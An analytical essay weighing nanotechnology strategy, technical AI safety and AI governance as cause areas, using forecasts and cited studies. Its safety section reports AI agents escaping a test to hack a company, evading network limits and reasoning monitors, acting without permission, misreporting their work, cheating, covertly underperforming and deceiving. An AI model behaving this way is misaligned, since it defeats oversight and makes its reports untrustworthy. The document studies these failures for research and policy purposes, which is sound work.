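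The advocates may have contributed to the problem. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied how young fields attract people and money, partly to learn lessons for work on AI risk. He suggests that advocates of molecular nanotechnology antagonized chemists by disparaging them and by appealing to the public before doing much technical work. It is hard to know how much this mattered, since the chemistry would have been difficult even without the conflict.

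Anyone who wanted to make the technology safe should have had mixed feelings about the lost funding, since more money might have produced a dangerous technology sooner. The episode is still discouraging for anyone hoping to influence a technology early, because the people who had thought longest about nanotechnology couldn't persuade the largest nanotechnology programme to work on what they meant by the word.

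### Two assessments of the cause

In 2015 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy did a "shallow investigation" of atomically precise manufacturing to decide whether it deserved further study, based mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Phoenix and Jones. It concluded that the technology would probably make weapons much easier to develop and produce, but found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous form might be possible within a decade if people agreed on a plan and invested heavily. The other three expected it to take longer.

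Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anything useful to fund. Policy research might achieve little until scientists agreed on feasibility. Technical research might help settle that question but also bring the danger closer. Drexler knew of no safety research agenda comparable to those that already existed for AI, although he suggested designing factories that could make only a limited range of products. The interviewees also thought a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise someone who watched the field closely, unless perhaps it came from a secret government project. This is a better reason to monitor the field than to staff it heavily.

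The researcher Ben Snodin gave a fuller assessment in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), after about nine months of full-time work on the question. He considered "advanced nanotechnology", which includes atomically precise manufacturing and anything else with similar powers. He put the chance that it is possible in principle at 20–70%. His median guess for its arrival, if it is possible, was 2110. He thought researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years.

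Snodin separated two ways that it could arrive by 2040:

- It could come before transformative AI. He gave this a 1–2% chance.
- Transformative AI could come first and then help to develop it. He multiplied a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible and a 40% chance that it would follow by 2040, which gives about 3%.

He thought work done now would probably matter much less if AI came first, because the world after that is so hard to plan for. The 1–2% is therefore the more relevant figure for someone choosing a career. He called all these numbers very rough and unstable.

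Snodin also did not know whether the technology would be good or bad overall. It might put weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs within reach of ordinary people, but it might lead states to replace their most dangerous weapons with more useful ones that are less likely to destroy civilisation. It could also produce much better computers and so bring transformative AI sooner. He tentatively concluded that nobody should try to speed it up, since faster progress might be hard to reverse, while waiting would bring more information. Even public discussion carries some risk, because it might attract people who want to build the technology.

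Snodin nevertheless wanted more people to work on strategy, where they could improve the forecasts, identify warning signs, and consider what they would do if they knew the technology was coming in ten years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* uses his figures to estimate that the field had the equivalent of about one full-time worker in 2022, and recommends at least two or three people working full time. Snodin asked for slightly less, with two or three people spending at least half their time on it within three years. For someone equally suited to nanotechnology strategy, AI safety, AI governance and biological risk, he would rank nanotechnology a bit below the others.

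That recommendation is modest enough to be reasonable even if the forecasts are very doubtful. A 1% chance of such a powerful technology is worth a few people's attention, provided they can find something useful to do and are careful about what they publish.

### Carbon atoms and designed proteins

One main route to atomically precise manufacturing starts with biological molecules such as proteins, and the other uses microscopes to move atoms or small molecules one at a time. Snodin thought the microscope route looked less promising, but that surprisingly quick progress on it was perhaps the most likely reason the technology would arrive sooner than he estimated, and some of that progress has now happened.

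At least one government did eventually fund what Drexler had meant by nanotechnology. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) records that the government put 40 million Canadian dollars into a 220-million-dollar project to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. The project belonged to CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose sister firm makes secure passports and currency. One intended product was a security feature that forgers couldn't copy.

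In May 2026 the company reported that it could place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a kind of microscope that normally scans a surface with a sharp tip. They turned the arrangement around, so that tall molecules standing on one surface acted as tips and tools for a flat silicon chip above them. The process works like this:

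1. The operators remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves a reactive site.
2. They choose a tool molecule that carries a carbon pair capped with iodine, and remove the cap.
3. They lower the chip towards the molecule in tiny steps until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. They pull the chip away. The bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.

The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and joined more pairs to some already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms. Single pairs landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The hardest step they measured succeeded 84% of the time. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reported removing single silicon atoms. The first tool often added carbon instead of removing silicon, so the researchers replaced its one germanium atom with carbon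 and slightly changed its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

These experiments weaken Smalley's objection by showing that a tool can hold a reactive fragment, put it in a chosen place and release it without other manipulators around it. But they don't show that machines could make a wide range of products this way, and *Mechanosynthesis* notes that they do not amount to a molecular assembler. The carbon experiments took place in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, and each transfer used up a tool molecule. Errors also accumulate. At a 93% success rate per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed less than once in a thousand tries, unless the operators could find and correct mistakes. Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by picking up stray silicon atoms.

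AI has probably changed the biological route more. Drexler proposed in 1981 that engineers could design proteins and use them to build machines that position other molecules. Protein design was the obstacle for decades because nobody could reliably predict how a new chain of amino acids would fold. AI systems such as AlphaFold now predict the shapes of proteins, and others propose new proteins with a desired shape. Drexler argues that this has reopened his original path, though he expects it to require several more generations of materials and devices. A protein of the right shape is only a component, and according to Snodin, nobody had shown as of 2022 that protein structures could position molecules for assembly.

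AI may also help with the microscopes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) described a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate individual molecules and could eventually relieve human operators of slow work.

All this makes advanced nanotechnology more likely by 2040 than it seemed in 2022, but it is less clear that early strategy work has become more valuable. Snodin's 16% estimate for transformative AI by 2040 now looks low. If the figure were 60% and his other guesses stayed the same, the chance that nanotechnology would follow AI by 2040 would rise from 3% to 12%. There would also be less time for nanotechnology to come first, so most of the added probability would be in scenarios where it follows AI, which is where he thought present work would help least. Drexler now writes mainly about AI and says that "AI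 is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary."

### Which work to do early

Drexler's forecast was off by at least a decade, and possibly by a century. Toby Ord considered how to allow for such errors in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group that studied how to choose between causes. He starts with "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who starts work early may choose the wrong danger or solution, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools.

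Some kinds of work are nonetheless best done early:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether a field is heading the wrong way. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- *Self-improvement* covers education, better organisation and lasting political influence, all of which pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
- *Growth* means raising money or recruiting people who will do more work later.
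- *Serial depth* matters when research has many stages and each must wait for the one before. Ord was least sure about this reason.

He guessed that specific research on a distant risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. In 2014 he was considering a danger from AI 25 to 35 years away, so he advised building up the field first and doing more technical research later. Someone who thinks transformative AI is five years away should draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning.

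The Foresight guidelines are a good example of nearsightedness. They set out detailed rules for self-replicating machines, which still don't exist, and by 2015 Drexler and Phoenix thought other dangers from the technology were more pressing. But Muehlhauser's account suggests that growth work can also go wrong when it comes too early, since the movement's outreach may have antagonised the scientists it needed. A commenter on Ord's essay similarly argued that a field attracts researchers by doing interesting research, while people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk.

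But the skills people develop working on one cause can still be useful in another. Drexler spent decades thinking about how a powerful technology might change the world, then applied that habit to AI. Snodin thought strategy work on nanotechnology, AI and biology would produce methods and findings that carry over from one field to another.

### A model of early and late risks

Ord's argument favours waiting, but there is an important exception. If a danger might come soon, only people working now can do anything about it, and there may be very few of them. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula for comparing a little extra work on two risks, A and B:

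v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A)

For any risk X, the symbols mean the following:

- v(X) is the expected value of one more unit of work on X, which comes from its chance of averting an existential catastrophe.
- p(X) is the probability that people will have to face X at all.
- n(X) is how relevant a unit of work done now will be, allowing for nearsightedness.
- r(X) is the total relevant work that people will have done on X by the time they need a solution, in the cases where they do have to face it.

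The value of extra work is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Cotton-Barratt again assumes logarithmic returns, so one more unit of work raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/r, which is why r(B) is in the numerator. His full version also has a term for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty, which he dropped because it rarely matters much. If one problem's difficulty might span three orders of magnitude and another's six, the term changes the answer by at most a factor of two.

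He used the formula to compare two cases within AI safety. In one, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the other, it arrives in the 50 years after that. He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and their medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for the ratio of total work:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3

Extra work aimed at early AI therefore looked about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early AI much less likely. That multiple ranges from about 0.1, using the lowest figure they gave for each input, to about 150, using the highest.

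The formula assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today leaves the total 1% higher ever after. What counts then is h(X), the amount of work that people have already done:

v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × h(B)/h(A)

With a median of 3 for the ratio of past work, this gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.7, which slightly favours work aimed at later AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two versions. These views date from 2015, and many people would now put the chance of AI by 2035 far higher. The field is also much larger now.

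### Nanotechnology against AI

The same formula can compare one more person working on nanotechnology with one more working on AI. The inputs below are illustrative, and only one comes from a published estimate.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| p(nanotechnology) | 0.015 | The middle of Snodin's 1–2% |
| p(AI) | 0.9 | Assumed |
| n(nanotechnology)/n(AI) | 0.2 | Assumed, because nobody knows what form the technology will take |
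| r(AI)/r(nanotechnology) | 1,100 | Assumed, as if 1,100 people worked on AI for each one on nanotechnology |

The resulting ratio is 0.015/0.9 × 0.2 × 1,100, or about 3.7. On these numbers, the first person to work on nanotechnology does nearly four times as much good as another person in AI safety, although AI is 60 times as likely to be a problem that people have to face. Once ten people work on nanotechnology, the ratio falls to about 0.37, so another person does clearly more good in AI safety. The two options are equal when about four people work on nanotechnology. That is close to what Snodin recommended, but with so many invented inputs the match is partly a coincidence.

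The result depends heavily on the inputs. By one estimate, a few thousand people now work on AI risks, and using 3,000 instead of 1,100 would raise the first person's advantage to 10. The probabilities also cover different periods, since Snodin's figure stops at 2040 and the 0.9 for AI has no date. Replacing the 0.9 with his 16% for transformative AI by 2040, while keeping the 1,100, would raise the advantage to about 21.

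The assumption about r probably matters most. r stands for all the work done before the deadline, and today's headcount is a poor guide to that. Suppose one person works on nanotechnology and 1,100 on AI for the next 14 years. The totals are 14 and 15,400 person-years, and the ratio is still 1,100. Now suppose clear warning signs appear and 100 people join the nanotechnology work for the last five years. Its total rises to 514 person-years, and the first person's value falls from 3.7 times that of an AI safety worker to 0.1 times. Snodin and most of Open Philanthropy's interviewees expected warning signs long in advance, so this is a serious objection to the higher figure. The objection would be weaker if the AI field also grew, or if the newcomers depended on earlier groundwork.

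The formula also omits how bad each problem would be. It treats every unsolved problem as an existential catastrophe, but advanced nanotechnology might arrive without careful preparation and without causing one. If that made it a tenth as dangerous as AI, the 3.7 would become 0.37 even for the first person. The formula does not account for work that makes things worse, such as strategy research that inspires someone to build the technology sooner. Logarithmic returns are also doubtful at the very beginning of a field, where the formula gives the first person an enormous advantage even if one person can accomplish nothing alone.

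I would still want one or two people working on the problem, preferably chemists or physicists who would be less useful in AI safety. They would spend much of their time watching for signs that the technology was getting closer. The carbon experiments of 2026 are one. More worrying signs would be tools that work at room temperature, many tools operating in parallel, or a machine that can make its own replacement parts.

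## Technical AI safety research: does the available work reduce the risk?

The comparison with nanotechnology assumed that adding another AI safety researcher does some good. Someone can accept that AI may transform the world, or even kill everyone, and still doubt that assumption. Today's safety methods might fail on the systems that matter most, or help companies build those systems sooner.

Most technical work takes one of four approaches. Training methods change how a model tends to behave. Interpretability researchers look inside a model to learn what it is computing. Evaluations are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In oversight, people or other AI systems watch what a model does.

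### Evidence that the methods work

One of the clearest results on training came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. After they trained two models against a single type of covert action, the rate across 26 tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The training carried over to other types, which is encouraging because nobody can list every way a future system might deceive people. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected one.

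Models that people use have changed too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI then built a test of whether a model stays within its permitted target. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never went outside the target in this test. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went outside it 48% of the time when run without safeguards, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Comparing two products also can't show how much of the difference came from safety research.

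Interpretability has less evidence behind it, though it has begun to help with models that recognise tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and found that it misbehaved somewhat more often. Such checks can help developers decide how far to trust a good test result, but don't make the model safer by themselves.

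Evaluations have a better record of changing what developers do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how OpenAI dropped a release planned for October 2026 because, in tests, the model sometimes carried on without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. That was a costly decision for a company competing for business customers. But evaluations also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to another model after failures that its existing tests had not caught. It used those failures to design new tests, training and monitoring before restoring limited access. Developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their public models in 2025.

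OpenAI now also requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. On 20 September the system caught a research model that had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the alert came after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

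Some of this monitoring relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, a method that is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when told to try. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading them in some tests and shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

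Safety research affects what companies do, and it probably makes current models behave better. There is much less evidence that it will work on systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because those systems would be the best at recognising tests and evading monitors. Customers don't want agents that exceed their instructions, so companies have commercial reasons to do some of this work themselves. An extra researcher therefore probably adds most by working on problems that don't yet bother customers.

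### How many people already work on it

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 300 of them did technical research in 2022 and 600 in 2025, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar things. He listed organisations that work on AI safety, then used their websites, staff profiles and publications to guess how many people at each one worked on it.

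This method misses people who do safety research at places that don't describe it that way, including many academics. It also has errors in both directions. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, while a member of a university centre said it had about 18 technical workers, not the 10 listed. McAleese's estimates for past years have tended to rise as he found more organisations, and one reader inferred that the 2025 total might be 50–100% too low. Correcting for this would bring the total closer to the few thousand that 80,000 Hours uses.

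If returns are logarithmic and other things are equal, the value of adding another technical safety researcher has halved since 2022 because the amount of research has doubled. But the number of people making AI more capable seems to have grown faster. McAleese's fitted curve has technical safety staff growing by 21% a year, while a commenter guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30–40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, although many of them are not researchers.

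Whether that comparison matters depends on the problem. If making AI safe means solving a fixed set of puzzles, progress depends on how many people work on them. But if each new generation of models brings new failures, safety researchers have to keep pace with the rest of the industry. The experience with Astra suggests that at least some safety work is of the second kind.

A 2026 count of conference papers gives a very different estimate of growth. In 2019, the three main machine learning conferences accepted 2,701 papers, of which nine (0.3%) were about AI safety. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, 999 of the 11,979 accepted papers (8.3%) were about AI safety. The number of safety papers had risen more than a hundredfold, while the total number of papers had risen about fourfold.

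A language model classified these papers from their titles and abstracts, and put work on fairness, factual accuracy and general reliability in other categories. Much of the growth came from outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The two counts are compatible because academics can work on safety without appearing in a staff list like McAleese's.

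The conference count helps show which topics are crowded, but it doesn't measure how much a paper would help to prevent a catastrophe. Over the whole period, interpretability had 657 papers, training methods had 457, scheming and deception had 34, and control (preventing harm even from a model that may be trying to cause it) had nine. Control researchers often publish online instead of at conferences, so the real gap is smaller, but someone equally good at interpretability and control should probably choose control.

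### Does safety research speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that made AI more marketable. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to teach machines goals that nobody can write down. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which used the same method, came out later that year and set off a rush of investment.

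Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found something similar. He added that holding it back would have hidden what models could already do and made later progress more sudden. The first point is plausible, but it means the inventors deserve less credit for improving safety as well as less blame.

A broader worry is that much of what people call safety research may just measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this as follows:

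1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They used a statistical method to find the single factor that best explained the differences between the models. It accounted for 71% of the variation and gave each model a capability score.
3. They calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

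A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
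| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

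Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". They advised researchers to report these correlations and to work on problems that will persist as models grow.

This is good advice, but the study doesn't show that safety research makes AI more capable. The correlations mean that more capable models score better, which is a reason to doubt that some of the work is needed. Some of the benchmarks were also odd measures of safety. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, counted as a safety benchmark because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A method that helped the supervisors would be valuable even though GPQA scores track capability.

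Newer evidence suggests that capability won't solve the problem by itself. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models, so this is weak evidence that smarter models behave worse. Safety also differed between developers among models with similar knowledge. This suggests that developers' choices matter, although the study can't identify which ones.

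Wang and colleagues also found problems with the safety benchmarks. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. On one, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five of the 21 real models. An earlier review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), found that adding safety instructions to a model's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. There is still plenty of work for people who could build better tests or more effective safety methods.

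Some safety methods also make models slightly less capable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding positive writing about AI to the text that a model first learns from. This lowered average performance on seven capability tests by at most four percentage points. A loss that small might not stop companies from using the method, and the method seems unlikely to speed up progress, except by making the product more appealing.

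The relative size of the two fields is another reason to discount the objection. Suppose that 30,000 people work on making AI more capable and 600 on technical safety, and that a new safety researcher helps capabilities half as much as a new capabilities researcher would. That person adds about 0.17% to the safety effort and 0.0017% to the capabilities effort. The figures of 30,000 and one half are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if either were very different. However, this calculation applies to the average safety project, and the work on human feedback was far from average.

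The objection is strongest where safety work allows a company to proceed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one of these on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. Work on those requirements made the run less dangerous, but also helped make it possible. If OpenAI would have restarted at about the same time anyway, the work reduced risk and had almost no downside. If it would have waited much longer, some of the work's benefit was faster development rather than lower risk. Outsiders can't know which is true, and a researcher at such a company may not know either.

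### Having AI do the safety research

Many people in the field hope that AI systems will soon do most safety research. Researchers would build agents that can run safety experiments, use them to gather evidence that the next generation of agents is safe, and hand over more of the research with each generation. If this works, a few hundred people could produce far more research than a group that size normally would.

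Automated safety research has started to work on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, models trained with the best-scoring methods also did better than the original models on a hidden test.

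Chen and his co-authors also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans tackled, after about six hours on average. The contest was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and his co-authors caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs.

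AI is also getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. A separate coding agent ran every experiment, so the test measured only how well the participants designed experiments and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less computing on average, though the uncertainty is wide (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and at about a thirtieth of the cost. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

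Most of that skill is as useful for making AI more capable as for making it safe. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear feedback. Much capabilities research has such feedback, but the hardest safety questions, such as whether a model is being honest or how a future system will behave, do not. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. If the gap is real, automation may speed up capabilities research before it helps much with the most difficult safety work.

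Two more studies found that AI is weaker at choosing what to do. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still matter most when a project needs ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that people later published, and found that agents identified the right general directions more easily than the concrete approaches. But this test gives no credit to an AI with a better idea than anyone in the field, so it may understate what the agents can do.

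The most serious objection to the plan is that people may trust the results too much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Agents built from the same model tend to share assumptions, so a hundred studies that agree may all contain the same mistake. On questions that are hard to check, researchers could conclude that a dangerous system was safe. Human research has shared errors too, but the agents' errors may be harder to recognise.

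Agents may also do worse work without telling anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task was presented as safety research, compared with 16% when the same task was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct the research, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* gives excessive caution as the simplest explanation.

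The plan is still worth pursuing, because companies will use AI to speed up capabilities research whether or not anyone uses it for safety. But it changes which people the field needs. Agents can already search for ways to improve a safety score, so one more person doing that adds less each year. It is more useful to have people who can design a test that is hard to game, or notice when a hundred studies agree but share a flaw, especially before companies hand over most of the work to agents. An experienced researcher could start on this now, but a student who needs four years of training may find that agents have taken over much of the job by then, and should probably look for a way to contribute sooner.

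## AI governance: knowing that policy matters without knowing which policy helps

A safety method reduces risk only if developers use it, and a law can require them to. This makes it easy to see why AI policy matters, but it is much harder to say which policies would help.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2020, describes the difficulty, starting with an example of success. When the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and many people feared that some would reach terrorists or hostile states. Two foundations paid for a report on the danger, and its authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

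Muehlhauser had trouble finding intermediate goals for AI that were as clearly good as reducing the number of loose warheads. Intermediate goals are more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI" but broader than a single project. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by increasing growth, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe.

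Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty", because people don't know whether achieving the goal would have a positive or negative effect. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20, even though success is still twice as likely as harm. If the chance of harm is 40%, the expected value is zero. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in technical safety research, so Open Philanthropy spent much of its governance money on finding out which goals would help and on training people to pursue them later.

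### Surveys and lists

Two years later, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed people with knowledge of the field. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) reports that 107 of the 229 people contacted in October and November 2022 replied. They said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and what overall plan they thought could get humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI. The researchers released the ratings separately, with rules about sharing them.

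A list of 53 candidates is a sign of how unsettled the field was. One critic objected that polling people is the wrong method, and that it would be better to start from the desired outcome and work backwards. The survey predates ChatGPT, and one author later said that it had some odd omissions as a result.

Experts agree more about what companies should do. In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported that 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society overwhelmingly supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. But agreeing that a practice is good doesn't settle whether governments should require it, or what would happen if only some governments did.

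By 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to name some policy goals. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* included licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, independent testing, incident reporting, and emergency shutdown switches for large computing clusters. He warned that any of these could do more harm than good. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research, but he now weakly opposed them because they might bring transformative AI sooner.

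The economist Tyler Cowen could accept some of the proposals if regulators applied them liberally. He strongly opposed building security features into chips because he thought this would lead to total surveillance of computers and drive activity underground. He also complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the proposals.

A newer answer is for governments to prepare to regulate without yet deciding how. *Radical Optionality* recommends building strong regulatory institutions with flexible powers and access to the information they would need. This avoids much of the uncertainty about whether a policy will help or harm, because a government can leave a power unused if the danger proves smaller than people feared. But it can also fail to use the power when the danger is real, or use it for something else. The power is useful only if officials can tell when to use it, which depends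 largely on what companies are required to tell them.

### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report serious risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence they may act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by having companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the companies' claims.

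This mechanism reduces risk only indirectly, when someone uses the information to fix a problem or write a better rule. No one appears to have shown that SB 53 has prevented a serious incident. The law also has loopholes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own decisions. He worries that a company acting in bad faith could satisfy such requirements with little difficulty.

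New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline could matter because a report within three days might help officials warn other potential victims, while a report two weeks later is mainly useful for drafting future legislation.

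Illinois went further in July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build the most capable models must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its own safety framework, which outsiders can't learn from reading the framework. But the company still writes the framework, so a company with a weak one could pass the audit. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers.

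The audits don't start until 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers sometime in 2027 unless companies slow down. Mowshowitz puts the chance at somewhat less than half. Even on his view, there is a serious possibility that the audits will begin after they would have been most useful. In September 2026, California also passed two laws that create a framework for audits and a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

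The best evidence for outside scrutiny so far comes from a voluntary arrangement. Four researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as in previous years. Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward because of the report. The report also showed the limits of relying on a company's permission, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that organisations like METR still depend on company policies for access.

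### Laws that could stop a model

Disclosure won't help much if a company reports a danger and carries on. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission intervene by evaluating general-purpose models and restricting their access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

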